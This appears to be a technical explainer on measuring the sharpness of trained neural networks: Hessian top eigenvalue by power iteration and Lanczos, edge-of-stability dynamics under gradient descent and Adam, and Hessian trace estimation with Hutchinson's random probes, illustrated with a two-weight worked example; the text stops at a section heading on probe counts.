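# Sharpness measures for trained neural networks: top Hessian eigenvalue, Hessian trace, gradient-direction sharpness and average loss increase

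## The loss surface, the Hessian and the four measures

The sharpness of a trained neural network is how quickly its loss rises when its weights change slightly. A solution with low sharpness is called flat. Researchers measure sharpness because many of them suspect that flat solutions do better on new data, and because they want to know what kind of solution a given training algorithm reaches. Four measures are common. The top eigenvalue and the trace of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives with respect to the weights, describe the curvature of the loss around the solution. The other two measure the change in loss after a small move, either along the gradient or averaged over random directions.

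### Weights, loss and gradient

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which together form a vector w. The training loss L(w) is the average penalty for wrong outputs over the training examples. Classifiers mostly use cross-entropy, which grows as the network puts less probability on the correct label. The loss surface has one horizontal dimension for each weight, and its height at w is L(w).

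The gradient g = ∇L(w) is the vector of partial derivatives of the loss, one per weight. It points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and training repeatedly steps the opposite way. At a minimum, the gradient is zero and no small move lowers the loss. Real training runs stop near a minimum but seldom exactly on one, so a small gradient usually remains.

### Curvature and the Hessian

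Close to w, the second-order Taylor expansion gives a good approximation of the loss. For a step ε, in the form that Yu and Morozov (2026), in *Neural network optimization strategies and the topography of the loss landscape*, use, it reads

L(w + ε) ≈ L(w) + gᵀε + ½ εᵀHε

The term gᵀε is the change in loss due to slope, and ½ εᵀHε is the change due to curvature. The Hessian H is the square matrix with entries Hᵢⱼ = ∂²L/∂wᵢ∂wⱼ. Each row gives the rates at which one component of the gradient changes with each weight. At a minimum of the loss, the slope term is zero, so the loss rises by ½ εᵀHε, up to an error that shrinks as the cube of the step length.

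The curvature along a direction v is vᵀHv divided by vᵀv. A step of length ρ along v, starting from a minimum, raises the loss by ½ρ² times that number. An eigenvector of H is a direction that H only rescales, so that Hv = λv, and its eigenvalue λ is the curvature along it. Because H is symmetric, a network with n weights has n mutually perpendicular eigenvectors, and the curvature in any other direction is a weighted average of the n eigenvalues. The largest eigenvalue, λmax, is therefore the largest curvature in any direction. The trace of H, written tr H, is the sum of its diagonal entries. It equals the sum of the eigenvalues, so tr H divided by n is the average curvature. If an eigenvalue is negative, the loss bends downwards along its eigenvector. This cannot happen at a minimum, but it can happen at the point where a training run stops.

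### A two-weight example

A loss with only two weights, x = (x₁, x₂), makes this concrete:

L(x) = ½ xᵀHx, with H = [[4, 1], [1, 2]]

Multiplied out, the loss is L = 2x₁² + x₁x₂ + x₂². Its gradient is Hx = (4x₁ + x₂, x₁ + 2x₂), and its minimum is zero, at the origin. The curvature is 4 along the first axis and 2 along the second. The off-diagonal entry of 1 means that moving one weight changes the slope with respect to the other, so the direction in which the loss curves most lies along neither axis.

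The eigenvalues solve λ² − 6λ + 7 = 0, which gives 3 ± √2, or about 4.41 and 1.59. They add up to 6, which is also the sum of the diagonal entries. The steep eigenvector is roughly (0.92, 0.38) and the shallow one (−0.38, 0.92), so the contour lines of this loss are ellipses stretched along the shallow direction. A step of length 0.1 from the origin raises the loss by 0.0221 in the steep direction and by 0.0079 in the shallow one. The Taylor expansion is exact here because the loss is quadratic, but for a real network it is accurate only near the point of expansion.

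### Where the idea of flat minima came from

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber proposed in *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima* (1994) that training should look for large connected regions of weight space where the error stays roughly constant, and developed the idea at length in *Flat Minima* (1997). They argued that the weights at a sharp minimum must be specified with high precision, because a small rounding error would ruin the fit, while a few digits are enough at a flat minimum. A flat minimum therefore takes fewer bits to describe, and the minimum description length principle holds that shorter descriptions generalise better.

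Their algorithm searched for weights with a large box around them inside which the network's outputs hardly changed. One test used 200 noisy training points from two classes, where no method could get below 9.27% error. Ten ordinarily trained networks had errors 1.10 to 1.37 percentage points above that floor, and ten trained for flatness were at most 0.25 points above it. The networks had only 20 hidden units, and flatness meant the volume of a region, so the result did not involve Hessian eigenvalues.

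Modern interest in sharpness dates from the 2016 paper *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, by Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues. They trained six networks with two batch sizes, 256 examples and a tenth of the training set, and measured sharpness as the largest rise in loss they could find within a small box around the solution. Large batches gave sharper solutions and lower test accuracy on all six networks. For a deep convolutional network on the image dataset CIFAR-100, the larger batch raised sharpness from 13 to 422 and lowered test accuracy from 63.1% to 57.8%. They attributed this to small-batch gradients being noisy enough to push the weights out of narrow basins, so that the weights settle in a wide one.

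A larger increase in sharpness did not always come with a larger loss of accuracy, though. With large batches, a simple network trained on handwritten digits became more than 160 times sharper but lost only 0.2 points of accuracy, whereas the CIFAR-100 network became about 33 times sharper and lost more than five points. Keskar and colleagues also sampled the loss around the large-batch solutions and found that it rose steeply only within a small subspace, around 5% of the whole space, and was fairly flat elsewhere. The same solution can therefore be sharp by a worst-case measure and fairly flat by an average one.

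*Muon Operates Beyond the Edge of Stability* (Čović, Lipshitz and colleagues, 2026) states the resulting conjecture, the flat minima hypothesis, as a prediction that sharpness correlates with the generalisation gap, the difference between performance on training data and on held-out data. The usual intuition treats the loss surface on new data as a slightly perturbed copy of the training surface. If the copy shifts a little sideways, the loss changes little for a network in a wide valley but rises sharply for one in a narrow ravine. The conjecture has never had a single agreed meaning, and *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017) points out that different works use "flat" in slightly different senses.

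### Why comparisons of optimisers include sharpness

Neural network losses have many minima, so training algorithms can differ in where they end up as well as in speed. Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* that the choice of algorithm helps determine which minimum training reaches, and therefore how the finished network behaves. Yu and Morozov trained four small networks on handwritten digits and found that a method that uses curvature reached much lower training loss than plain minibatch gradient descent. Its test loss was no better, so training loss alone would have ranked the two methods wrongly. Higher loss barriers also separated its solutions from one another. Sharpness measures are meant to quantify differences between solutions that training loss misses.

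An optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) averages the gradient over a small random batch of examples, multiplies it by a step size called the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the weights. Adam also divides each weight's step by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients. AdamW is Adam with a separate operation, called weight decay, that steadily shrinks the weights towards zero. Rescaling steps as Adam does amounts to multiplying the gradient by a matrix called the preconditioner. Adam's preconditioner is diagonal, with one factor per weight.

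Second-order optimisers use curvature, or an approximation to it. Newton's method, their ideal, multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Hessian, which shortens the step in steep directions and lengthens it in flat ones, but the full matrix is far too large for a big network. Shin, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *SASSHA*, study three affordable substitutes:

- AdaHessian divides each weight's step by a running estimate of that weight's own diagonal entry in the Hessian.
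- Sophia-H also uses an estimated Hessian diagonal, and caps the size of each weight's step.
- Shampoo rescales the gradient of each weight matrix as a whole, with matrices built from past gradients. Pascanu and colleagues describe it as a non-diagonal counterpart of Adam.

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, is an optimiser designed to find flat solutions. It moves the weights a short distance up the gradient, computes a second gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the original weights, so each update takes two backpropagations. SASSHA, an optimiser that Shin and colleagues propose, combines the SAM step with an estimated Hessian diagonal.

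Muon (Jordan, Jin and colleagues, 2024, *Muon*) takes a running sum of recent gradients for a weight matrix and replaces it with a nearly orthogonal matrix, so the update has about the same strength in all of the matrix's principal directions. It works only on the weight matrices of hidden layers. According to PyTorch's *Muon* documentation, biases and embeddings should be trained with a standard method such as AdamW.

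### The four measures

Shin and colleagues take four measures from the earlier literature and apply all of them to the same trained networks. With w* for the trained weights and ρ for the length of the step, the perturbation radius, which they set to 0.1, the measures are:

| Measure | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Top Hessian eigenvalue | λmax(H) | curvature in the steepest direction |
| Hessian trace | tr(H) | sum of the curvatures along all eigenvectors |
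| Gradient-direction sharpness | δL_grad = L(w* + ρ g/‖g‖) − L(w*) | rise in loss after a step of length ρ along the gradient at w* |
| Average loss increase | δL_avg = E[L(w* + ρ z/‖z‖) − L(w*)] | mean rise in loss over steps of length ρ in random directions z |

Here ‖g‖ is the length of g, z is a vector of independent Gaussian random numbers, and E is the average over draws of z.

The top eigenvalue and the trace measure curvature. They depend only on second derivatives at w*, so they don't depend on a step length or on the loss farther away. The gradient-direction sharpness and the average loss increase are differences between the actual loss at w* and the actual loss away from it. They therefore change with the step length ρ, and they include the effects of any slope remaining at w* and any bending of the surface that the quadratic approximation misses.

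The two kinds of measure also have different scales. At ρ = 0.1 the factor ½ρ² is 0.005, so where the quadratic approximation holds and the gradient is negligible, a step of length ρ along a direction with curvature 200 raises the loss by about 1. An eigenvalue in the hundreds can therefore occur alongside a loss difference below one.

### Getting at the Hessian without writing it down

The two measures based on loss differences take little computation. Gradient-direction sharpness needs one gradient and two evaluations of the loss, and the average loss increase needs one evaluation at w* and one more for each random direction. Forming the full Hessian to compute its top eigenvalue and trace would be impractical. A network with a million weights, which is small by present standards, has a Hessian with 10¹² entries, or four terabytes at four bytes each, and the number of entries grows with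 the square of the number of weights.

Both λmax and the trace can be estimated without forming the full Hessian H. Power iteration, the usual method for λmax, and Hutchinson's estimator, the usual one for the trace, use only Hessian-vector products Hv, each the same length as the gradient.

One way to get it is to compare two gradients. If the weights move by a small amount r in the direction v, the gradient changes by about r times Hv, so

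Hv ≈ [g(w + rv) − g(w)] / r

In the two-weight example, take x = (1, 1) and v = (1, 0). The gradient at x is (5, 3), and after a step of r = 0.1 along v it is (5.4, 3.1). The difference divided by 0.1 is (4, 1), the first column of H. On a real network r is hard to choose, as Pearlmutter (1993) explains in *Fast Exact Multiplication by the Hessian*. A large r adds error from the higher-order terms, while a small r loses precision, both when tiny numbers are added to large ones and when two nearly identical vectors are subtracted.

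Pearlmutter's remedy was to differentiate the gradient computation itself, which gives Hv exactly, up to rounding. *PyHessian* (Yao, Gholami and colleagues, 2019), a software library for Hessian measurements, uses a convenient form of the same idea. It computes the gradient, takes its dot product with v, and differentiates the result with respect to the weights. Since v is constant, the derivative of gᵀv is Hv. In the example, gᵀv is 4x₁ + x₂ and its derivatives are 4 and 1, which is the same answer as before but doesn't require choosing r.

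Estimates of the computation needed for a Hessian-vector product differ somewhat. Pearlmutter puts it at about one gradient computation, as do Yao and colleagues. Standard theory gives roughly four evaluations of the loss, compared with two for a gradient, and the textbook *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) allows about twelve. Dagréou, Ablin and colleagues (2024) timed an image network (ResNet34) and two transformers (ViT and BERT) on one GPU for *How to compute Hessian-vector products?*, a post on the blog track of the machine-learning conference ICLR. With the JAX library, a product took two to three times as long as a gradient. With PyTorch, whose tools for this were still immature, it took four to five times as long on the two transformers.

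These figures are for one batch, and the compute grows in proportion to the number of examples. One Hessian-vector product for the loss over a whole training set therefore takes about as much compute as two or three gradient passes through the data, and a method that needs fifty products takes as much as a substantial training run. Recovering the entire Hessian this way would take one product per weight, or a million products for the million-weight network.

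## Top Hessian eigenvalue, found by power iteration

The top Hessian eigenvalue, λmax, is the largest curvature in any direction, so at a minimum it gives a worst case. Among all steps of length ρ or less, the largest rise in loss is about

½ρ²λmax

To second order, a step of length ρ from a minimum along the top eigenvector raises the loss by ½ρ²λ_max, where λ_max is the top Hessian eigenvalue. No other step of that length raises it more, because no direction has larger curvature. If training stopped short of a minimum, the remaining gradient g can add at most ρ‖g‖ to this increase.

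The top eigenvalue gives only the largest curvature, so a network with one direction of curvature 100 has the same λmax as a network with a thousand such directions. Yao and colleagues warn that in a network with millions of weights the top eigenvalues may not represent the whole loss surface. Their library PyHessian therefore also computes the trace and the full distribution of eigenvalues.

### Power iteration step by step

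Multiplying a vector by H stretches its component along each eigenvector by that eigenvector's eigenvalue. After many multiplications the component with the largest eigenvalue dominates. Power iteration exploits this as follows:

1. Draw a random vector v, with one Gaussian number per weight, and divide it by its length.
2. Compute the Hessian-vector product Hv.
3. Compute the directional curvature vᵀHv. Since v has length 1, this is the current estimate of λmax.
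4. Replace v with Hv divided by its own length, and go back to step 2.
5. Stop when the estimate changes by less than a chosen fraction from one round to the next, or after a set number of rounds.

The random start, the Hessian-vector product and the normalisation follow PyHessian's published pseudocode. It sets no tolerance and no limit on the number of rounds, so any λmax computed this way should be reported with both. For the eigenvalue distributions of their CIFAR-10 networks, Yao and colleagues computed the Hessian on all 50,000 training images. Deflation finds the second eigenvalue by running the loop again and removing the component of v along the first eigenvector in every round.

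In the two-weight example, H = [[4, 1], [1, 2]] and the top eigenvalue is 3 + √2, about 4.414. Power iteration starts here from v = (1, 0). The product Hv is (4, 1), so the first estimate is 4. Dividing (4, 1) by its length, 4.123, gives the next v, (0.970, 0.243). For this v, Hv is (4.123, 1.455), so the second estimate is 0.970 × 4.123 + 0.243 × 1.455, or 4.353.

| Round | v | Estimate vᵀHv | Distance from 3 + √2 |
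|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 4 | 0.414 |
| 2 | (0.970, 0.243) | 4.353 | 0.061 |
| 3 | (0.943, 0.333) | 4.406 | 0.008 |
| 4 | (0.931, 0.365) | 4.413 | 0.001 |

The vector is converging to the top eigenvector, (0.924, 0.383). With a tolerance of 1%, the loop stops after the fourth round, when the estimate changes by only 0.16%.

### How fast the estimate converges

Write the starting vector as c₁u₁ + c₂u₂ + …, where the u's are the eigenvectors. After k products it has become, apart from its length,

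c₁u₁ + c₂(λ₂/λ₁)ᵏu₂ + c₃(λ₃/λ₁)ᵏu₃ + …

Each round multiplies the part of v outside the top eigenvector's direction by λ₂/λ₁. The estimate vᵀHv is an average of the eigenvalues, weighted by the squares of v's coefficients in the eigenvector basis, so each round multiplies its error by (λ₂/λ₁)². In the example, λ₂/λ₁ is 0.359 and its square is 0.129. The errors in the table are multiplied by 0.148, 0.132 and 0.129 in successive rounds.

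The method fails if c₁ is exactly zero. Starting from the shallow eigenvector, it would return 1.586 at every iteration. A random start practically rules this out, but in a network with a million weights the component along u₁ is typically only about a thousandth of the vector's length, so the first estimate is close to the average curvature, which is usually far below λmax. This low first estimate matters little if λ₁ is much larger than the other eigenvalues. If λ₁ is 100 times larger than every other eigenvalue, each product makes the component along u₁ 100 times larger relative to the others.

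### Where power iteration goes wrong

Power iteration converges slowly when the top two eigenvalues are close. Cutting the error in the eigenvalue estimate by a factor of 100 takes about 22 rounds when λ₂/λ₁ is 0.9 and about 230 when it is 0.99. Slow convergence harms the estimate less than these counts suggest, because any mixture of two eigenvectors with curvatures 100 and 99 has a curvature between 99 and 100. However, the eigenvector can be badly wrong without the stopping rule detecting it, which matters when plotting the loss along the top eigenvectors, as Yao and colleagues do.

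Power iteration can also return a negative eigenvalue, because it finds the eigenvalue with the largest absolute value. If the eigenvalues are 5, 4 and −6, it returns −6. If the largest positive and largest negative eigenvalues have equal absolute value, the estimate settles on a number between them that is not an eigenvalue. *There is a Singularity in the Loss Landscape* (2022) found that the largest positive eigenvalues were always larger in absolute value than the negative ones in image networks trained on CIFAR-10 with plain gradient descent. *HessFormer* (2025), however, measured large negative eigenvalues in the Pythia language models on small samples of their training data. These disappeared with larger samples, but on a dataset outside the training data they remained even when more data was used.

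Shifting the eigenvalues fixes this. If the first run returns −6, a second run on H + 6I (I is the identity matrix), which has the eigenvalues 11, 10 and 0, returns 11. Subtracting 6 gives the wanted 5. The shift slows convergence because it raises the ratio of the second-largest eigenvalue to the largest from 0.8 to 0.91. *Neumann Optimizer* (2017) describes the opposite shift, which subtracts λmax from every eigenvalue to find the most negative one.

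λmax tends to be larger when measured on a small batch than on the full dataset. The full Hessian is the average of the Hessians of the single examples, and the top eigenvalue of an average is never larger than the average of the top eigenvalues. For example, the Hessians [[4, 0], [0, 0]] and [[0, 0], [0, 4]] each have a λmax of 4, but their average has a λmax of 2 because the two are steep in different directions. The same batch must be used throughout a run of power iteration, because changing the batch changes the matrix and leaves the iteration with nothing fixed to converge to. *Blurs Behave Like Ensembles* (2021) runs power iteration separately on each minibatch and reports all the resulting values, which takes much less memory than working with the entire dataset.

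Finally, the Hessian-vector product may be unavailable. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues, 2026) points out that large language models use fast attention kernels such as Flash Attention, which typically have no code for second derivatives. It adds that the iterative methods can need hundreds of rounds and may not converge, and that most studies of λmax therefore stop at around 10 million weights. Comparing two gradients instead needs only first derivatives, but brings back the problem of choosing the step r. The paper's own substitute, critical sharpness, uses only evaluations of the loss.

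### Lanczos iteration

Whereas power iteration keeps only the latest vector, Lanczos iteration uses all of them. It starts with a unit vector q₁, computes Hq₁, removes the part that lies along q₁, and scales the remainder to length 1 to get q₂. It then computes Hq₂, removes the parts along q₁ and q₂, scales the remainder to get q₃, and so on. The dot products of each q with each Hq form a small matrix T, with one row per round, whose only non-zero entries lie on the diagonal and directly beside it. The largest and smallest eigenvalues of T approximate those of H, and a standard routine computes the eigenvalues of T almost instantly.

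From q₁ = (1, 0) in the two-weight example, Hq₁ is (4, 1). The overlap is 4 and the remainder is (0, 1), which becomes q₂. After the second product, T equals H, so Lanczos gives the exact value, 3 + √2, whereas two products of power iteration gave 4.353. With more weights, Lanczos takes more products to reach the exact value. In exact arithmetic, it is still never further from λmax than power iteration after the same number of products, because the combinations it searches include the latest power-iteration vector. Its advantage is largest when the top eigenvalues are close. The number of rounds grows in proportion to 1 over the relative gap for power iteration, and roughly with the square root of that for Lanczos.

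According to *Cockpit* (2021), a debugging tool for neural network training, power iteration can need more than 100 times as many arithmetic operations as an eigenvalue solver from the Arnoldi family, which includes Lanczos. Cockpit still uses power iteration because those solvers were available only on CPUs, not on the GPUs used for training.

The last round of Lanczos also gives an error bound with no extra computation. *Algorithms for solving optimization problems arising from deep neural net models* (2018) explains that some eigenvalue of H must lie within this distance of the estimate. The bound does not prove that this eigenvalue is the largest.

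The drawback of Lanczos is its memory use. Rounding errors gradually make the q vectors less orthogonal, and the method then finds copies of eigenvalues it already has. Preventing this requires storing every vector and correcting each new one against all the others. For a model with 7 billion weights, one vector takes 28 gigabytes at four bytes per weight, so a hundred take 2.8 terabytes. The Lanczos code in *HessFormer* omits the correction and spreads the vectors over chunks. Power iteration is adequate when memory is tight and a rough λmax is enough. Lanczos is better for finding several eigenvalues, clustered eigenvalues or the negative end of the spectrum. PyHessian uses a version of Lanczos for the full distribution of eigenvalues.

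The traces of H and H² give an upper bound on λmax without iteration. Omae, Sakai and colleagues (2026), in *Wolkowicz-Styan Upper Bound on the Hessian Eigenspectrum for Cross-Entropy Loss*, use the fact that the largest of n numbers is at most their mean plus √(n − 1) times their standard deviation, both of which follow from the two traces. In the example, the mean is 3 and the standard deviation is √2, and the bound is exact. In a large network with k equally steep directions and no curvature elsewhere, the bound is too high by a factor of about √k. For a classifier with one hidden layer, they derive an explicit formula for the bound in terms of the size of the weights, the width of the hidden layer and how nearly orthogonal the training examples are.

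### Gradient descent and the edge of stability

λmax also limits the learning rate. Suppose that gradient descent with learning rate η runs on a quadratic loss with curvature a along some eigenvector. Each step multiplies the distance to the minimum along that eigenvector by 1 − ηa. With a = 20 and η = 0.09 the factor is −0.8, so the weights jump back and forth across the minimum but get closer. With η = 0.11 the factor is −1.2, and each jump lands further away. The dividing line is a = 2/η. Since the eigenvectors do not affect one another, gradient descent is unstable as soon as λmax exceeds 2/η.

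Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, found that the curvature of a neural network's loss adjusts to the learning rate, whereas the classical advice was to measure the curvature and choose a learning rate to suit it. They trained many architectures with gradient descent on the full dataset and tracked λmax, which for the larger CIFAR-10 runs they computed on 5,000 of the 50,000 images. λmax kept rising until it reached 2/η, where η is the learning rate, then hovered at or slightly above that value for the rest of training. They named this regime the edge of stability.

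In one run with η = 0.01, the threshold was 200. Once λmax crossed it, the weights began to oscillate along the top eigenvector with growing swings. The loss spiked about 215 steps later, then kept falling unevenly. On a quadratic loss, the weights would have diverged. *Non-Euclidean Gradient Descent Operates at the Edge of Stability* (Islamov, Crawshaw and colleagues, 2026) credits Damian and colleagues (2023) with the explanation that the third-order term of the Taylor expansion, which is negligible for small swings, pushes the weights towards lower curvature when the swings get large.

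Changing the learning rate mid-run shows that the threshold 2/η limits λmax. Cohen and colleagues trained a network at η = 2/200 until λmax had settled, then cut η to 2/300. λmax began to climb at once and stopped only when it was back at the edge of stability, now at 300. In a VGG-type image network trained with extremely small steps, λmax rose from 6.3 at the start to a peak of 2,227.6. Training that network while staying below the threshold throughout would have taken at least 16,622 steps, compared with 329 steps at η = 0.16, where the threshold is 12.5.

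The next few eigenvalues also rose to near 2/η, so gradient descent tends to produce the closely spaced eigenvalues that slow power iteration.

The rule can fail in wide or shallow networks, or on easy datasets, where λmax may rise too little to reach the threshold. With cross-entropy loss, λmax also usually drops at the end of training. In a two-class problem, the loss curvature for a single example contains the factor p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the network gives the correct label. This factor falls from 0.09 at p = 0.9 to 0.0099 at p = 0.99. As the network becomes more confident, λmax therefore falls even though the outputs are no less sensitive to the weights.

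A measured eigenvalue somewhat above the threshold is not necessarily an error. Itin (2026), in *Physics-Inspired Optimizers beyond the Edge of Stability*, showed that instability sets in late because curvature rises gradually. With a momentum coefficient of 0.9 and curvature rising slowly from half the threshold, the theory predicts that the optimizer leaves the minimum when curvature reaches 1.08 times the threshold. Noise shortens this delay.

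Minibatch noise also lowers the level at which λmax settles. In SGD runs by Cohen and colleagues, λmax reached 2/η with large batches and stayed lower with smaller ones, at a value they could not predict from the settings. *Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2024) reports that the quantity that settles at 2/η is the curvature of each minibatch's loss along that minibatch's gradient, averaged over batches, and that the full-batch λmax stays below it.

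### Adam and the preconditioned Hessian

For Adam, the curvature that determines stability is the top eigenvalue of the preconditioned Hessian, P^(−1/2) H P^(−1/2), where P is the diagonal matrix of the numbers by which Adam divides each weight's step. If the divisors in the two-weight example are 4 and 1, the preconditioned Hessian is [[1, 0.5], [0.5, 2]]. Its top eigenvalue is 2.207, half the raw value of 4.414, even though the network and its loss are the same.

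In *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability* (2022), Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues trained networks with full-batch Adam and found that this eigenvalue levels off at (2 + 2β₁)/((1 − β₁)η), where β₁ is Adam's momentum coefficient. At the usual β₁ = 0.9, that is 38/η. The eigenvalue also levelled off in several kinds of image network and with seven other adaptive optimisers, each with its own threshold. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025) uses the same condition, without momentum, to explain sudden jumps in the training loss.

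| Optimiser, full batch | Matrix | Threshold | At η = 0.01 and momentum 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | H | 2/η | 200 (no momentum) |
| With heavy-ball momentum β | H | (2 + 2β)/η | 380 |
| With Nesterov momentum β | H | (2 + 2β)/((1 + 2β)η) | 136 |
| Adam | preconditioned H | (2 + 2β₁)/((1 − β₁)η) | 3,800 |

With Adam, unlike gradient descent, the raw λmax usually kept rising in these runs after the preconditioned value had levelled off. Cohen and colleagues examined 200 steps of one run to see why. When the preconditioned curvature crossed the threshold, the weights oscillated and the gradients grew. Larger gradients enlarged the divisors in P, which brought the preconditioned curvature back under the threshold without lowering the raw curvature, and the cycle repeated. When they froze P, the raw λmax mostly stopped rising, as it does in gradient descent. At a larger learning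 rate, instability also drove Adam into regions where the raw curvature was lower.

A smaller learning rate therefore leads Adam to a sharper solution. When a wide residual network was trained on CIFAR-100 to a training loss of 0.1, its raw λmax was larger at smaller learning rates η. It was also larger at smaller β₂, which controls how slowly the divisors change.

Kalra and colleagues trained transformers on text with AdamW, first raising the learning rate, then holding it steady and finally lowering it. The preconditioned λmax fell as the learning rate rose, stayed at the threshold while the rate was steady, and rose again as the rate was lowered. A measurement on the finished network thus depends on how far the schedule had lowered the learning rate by the end of training.

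### Optimisers that measure distance differently

Islamov and colleagues extended the account to optimisers that measure the length of a step in some other way than the usual Euclidean one. Their argument begins with the average curvature D between two successive positions of the weights. For gradient descent, one step changes the loss by

−η(1 − ½ηD)‖g‖²

so the loss falls exactly when D is below 2/η. If the loss first falls steadily and then oscillates, D must first be below 2/η and then oscillate around it. The same formula holds for the other optimisers, with a different measure of the gradient's length.

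Their generalised sharpness is the largest value of dᵀHd over all d of length 1, where the optimiser determines how length is measured. With Euclidean length it equals λmax. With Adam-style rescaling it equals the top eigenvalue of the preconditioned Hessian. If the length of d is its largest absolute entry, the maximum in the two-weight example is at d = (1, 1), giving a generalised sharpness of 4 + 1 + 1 + 2 = 8, compared with a λmax of 4.414. In general, no efficient method finds this last maximum exactly, so they estimated it by searching from many random starts, and the estimate can be too low.

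In full-batch training on CIFAR-10 with this optimiser, the generalised sharpness stabilised near 2/η while the ordinary λmax stayed well below, so a low λmax did not mean that training was far from instability. The theory also covers the idealised method that underlies Muon, but Čović and colleagues found that Muon itself exceeds the threshold.

### Comparing optimisers that use different learning rates

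λmax partly reflects the learning rate, so two optimisers with different learning rates are not compared on equal terms. For full-batch gradient descent the dependence is almost total. A run at η = 0.01 that reaches the edge of stability ends up near 200 and a run at η = 0.1 near 20, however similar the two networks may be otherwise. Multiplying λmax by η/2 does not help, because the result is then about 1 for every such run and carries no information about the solution.

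With Adam, the raw λmax has no fixed ceiling, but it still depends on the learning rate and β₂. Cohen and colleagues mention an earlier result in which a VGG network trained with an adaptive optimiser had 40 times the λmax of one trained with SGD. This ratio alone doesn't show how much of the difference is due to the optimiser rather than the learning rates.

Their own comparison of Adam with momentum gradient descent deals with this by sweeping the learning rate of both. For each run they plotted λmax at the solution against the number of steps needed to reach it. At the same training speed, Adam's solutions were generally much sharper. But momentum at a small learning rate found sharper solutions than Adam at a large one, so a comparison at a single setting of each could have shown either optimiser finding the sharper solution. Whether sharper solutions also do worse on test data is a separate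 question, and Cohen and colleagues did not claim in 2021 that λmax is connected with generalisation.

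## Hessian trace, estimated with random probes

The Hessian trace, tr H, is the sum of the curvatures along all the eigenvectors, whereas λmax is the curvature along only one. The trace is also the sum of the diagonal entries Hᵢᵢ, which are the curvatures along each weight's axis. The two sums agree because H = UΛUᵀ, where the columns of U are the orthonormal eigenvectors and Λ is a diagonal matrix of the eigenvalues. Moving the first factor of a product to the end doesn't change the trace, so tr(UΛUᵀ) = tr(ΛUᵀU) = tr Λ. In the two-weight example, the trace is 6.

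### Trace and average curvature

The average curvature, tr(H)/n for n weights, is also the expected curvature along a random direction. The trace therefore determines how much a short random step raises the loss on average. *A Modern Analysis of Hutchinson's Trace Estimator* (Skorski, 2020) plots the Hessian of a 7,840-weight linear classifier of handwritten digits. The diagonal entries average about 0.25, so the trace is about 1,960.

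Dividing the trace by the number of weights doesn't change the ranking of networks with the same architecture, but it can reverse the ranking of networks of different sizes, because the average falls when a network gains weights that don't affect the loss. Adding 98 such weights to the two-weight example leaves the trace at 6 but lowers the average curvature from 3 to 0.06.

The term "mean curvature" is ambiguous. Böttcher and Wheeler (2022), in *Visualizing high-dimensional loss landscapes with Hessian directions*, use it for the trace divided by n, while Gamba, Azizpour and Björkman (2023), in *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent*, use it for the trace itself. Gamba and colleagues found that the trace peaks near the width at which a network is just large enough to fit its training set. Their convolutional networks ranged from 510 to 1.56 million weights, so dividing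 by n would have considerably changed the shape of the curve of trace against width.

### Hutchinson's estimator

Multiplying H by a vector with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere gives column i, which contains the diagonal entry Hᵢᵢ. Reading off the whole diagonal this way takes one Hessian-vector product per weight. Hutchinson's estimator needs far fewer, because each of its random vectors, called probe vectors, involves all the weights at once:

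1. Draw a probe vector v with one entry per weight, each +1 or −1 with equal probability.
2. Compute the Hessian-vector product Hv.
3. Take the dot product vᵀHv.
4. Repeat with fresh probes and average the results.

According to Meyer, Musco and colleagues (2020), in *Hutch++*, Girard had earlier suggested Gaussian probes, and Hutchinson suggested the random signs. The proof that the estimator is unbiased, meaning correct on average, covers both. The number vᵀHv is a 1 × 1 matrix, so it equals its own trace, and moving the first factor to the end gives

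vᵀHv = tr(vᵀHv) = tr(Hvvᵀ)

The matrix vvᵀ has the entries vᵢvⱼ. On the diagonal these are vᵢ², with mean 1. Off the diagonal, vᵢ and vⱼ are independent with mean zero, so their product also has mean zero. Hence E[vvᵀ] is the identity matrix I, and since H does not depend on v,

E[vᵀHv] = tr(H E[vvᵀ]) = tr(HI) = tr H

The proof assumes only that the probe's entries are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, so it holds even when H has negative eigenvalues or the weights are not at a minimum.

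In the two-weight example, the probe (1, 1) gives Hv = (5, 3) and vᵀHv = 8. The probe (1, −1) gives Hv = (3, −1) and vᵀHv = 4. Flipping both signs of a probe leaves vᵀHv unchanged, so the other two sign patterns give the same values. A random probe therefore gives 8 or 4 with equal probability, and the mean is 6, the true trace.

### Variance with random signs and with Gaussian numbers

Multiplying out vᵀHv separates the signal from the noise:

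vᵀHv = Σᵢ Hᵢᵢvᵢ² + 2 Σᵢ﹤ⱼ Hᵢⱼvᵢvⱼ

With random signs, every vᵢ² is exactly 1, so the first sum equals the trace and all the noise comes from the second. Each product vᵢvⱼ has variance 1, and products for different pairs are uncorrelated, so the variance is four times the sum of Hᵢⱼ² over pairs, or twice the sum of the squared off-diagonal entries. In the example, the variance is 2 × (1 + 1) = 4 and the standard deviation is 2, which matches the results of 8 and 4 around a mean of 6.

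With Gaussian probes, vᵢ² also fluctuates, with variance 2, so each diagonal entry adds 2Hᵢᵢ² to the variance of the estimate. The total is twice the sum of all the squared entries, here 2 × (16 + 1 + 1 + 4) = 44. Averaging m probes divides the variance by m for both kinds of probe, so in this example eleven Gaussian probes give the same variance as one random-sign probe.

In large networks, random-sign probes seldom have much lower variance than Gaussian probes. Suppose that a single eigenvalue λ dominates and its eigenvector is spread evenly over n weights. Every entry of H is then λ/n in size, and the diagonal accounts for only 1/n of the sum of squares. With a million weights, removing the diagonal's contribution barely changes the variance. This may explain why Meyer and colleagues describe the two kinds of probe as performing similarly, although Dharangutte and Musco (2021), in *Dynamic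 Trace Estimation*, report that random signs tend to work better in practice.

### How many probes

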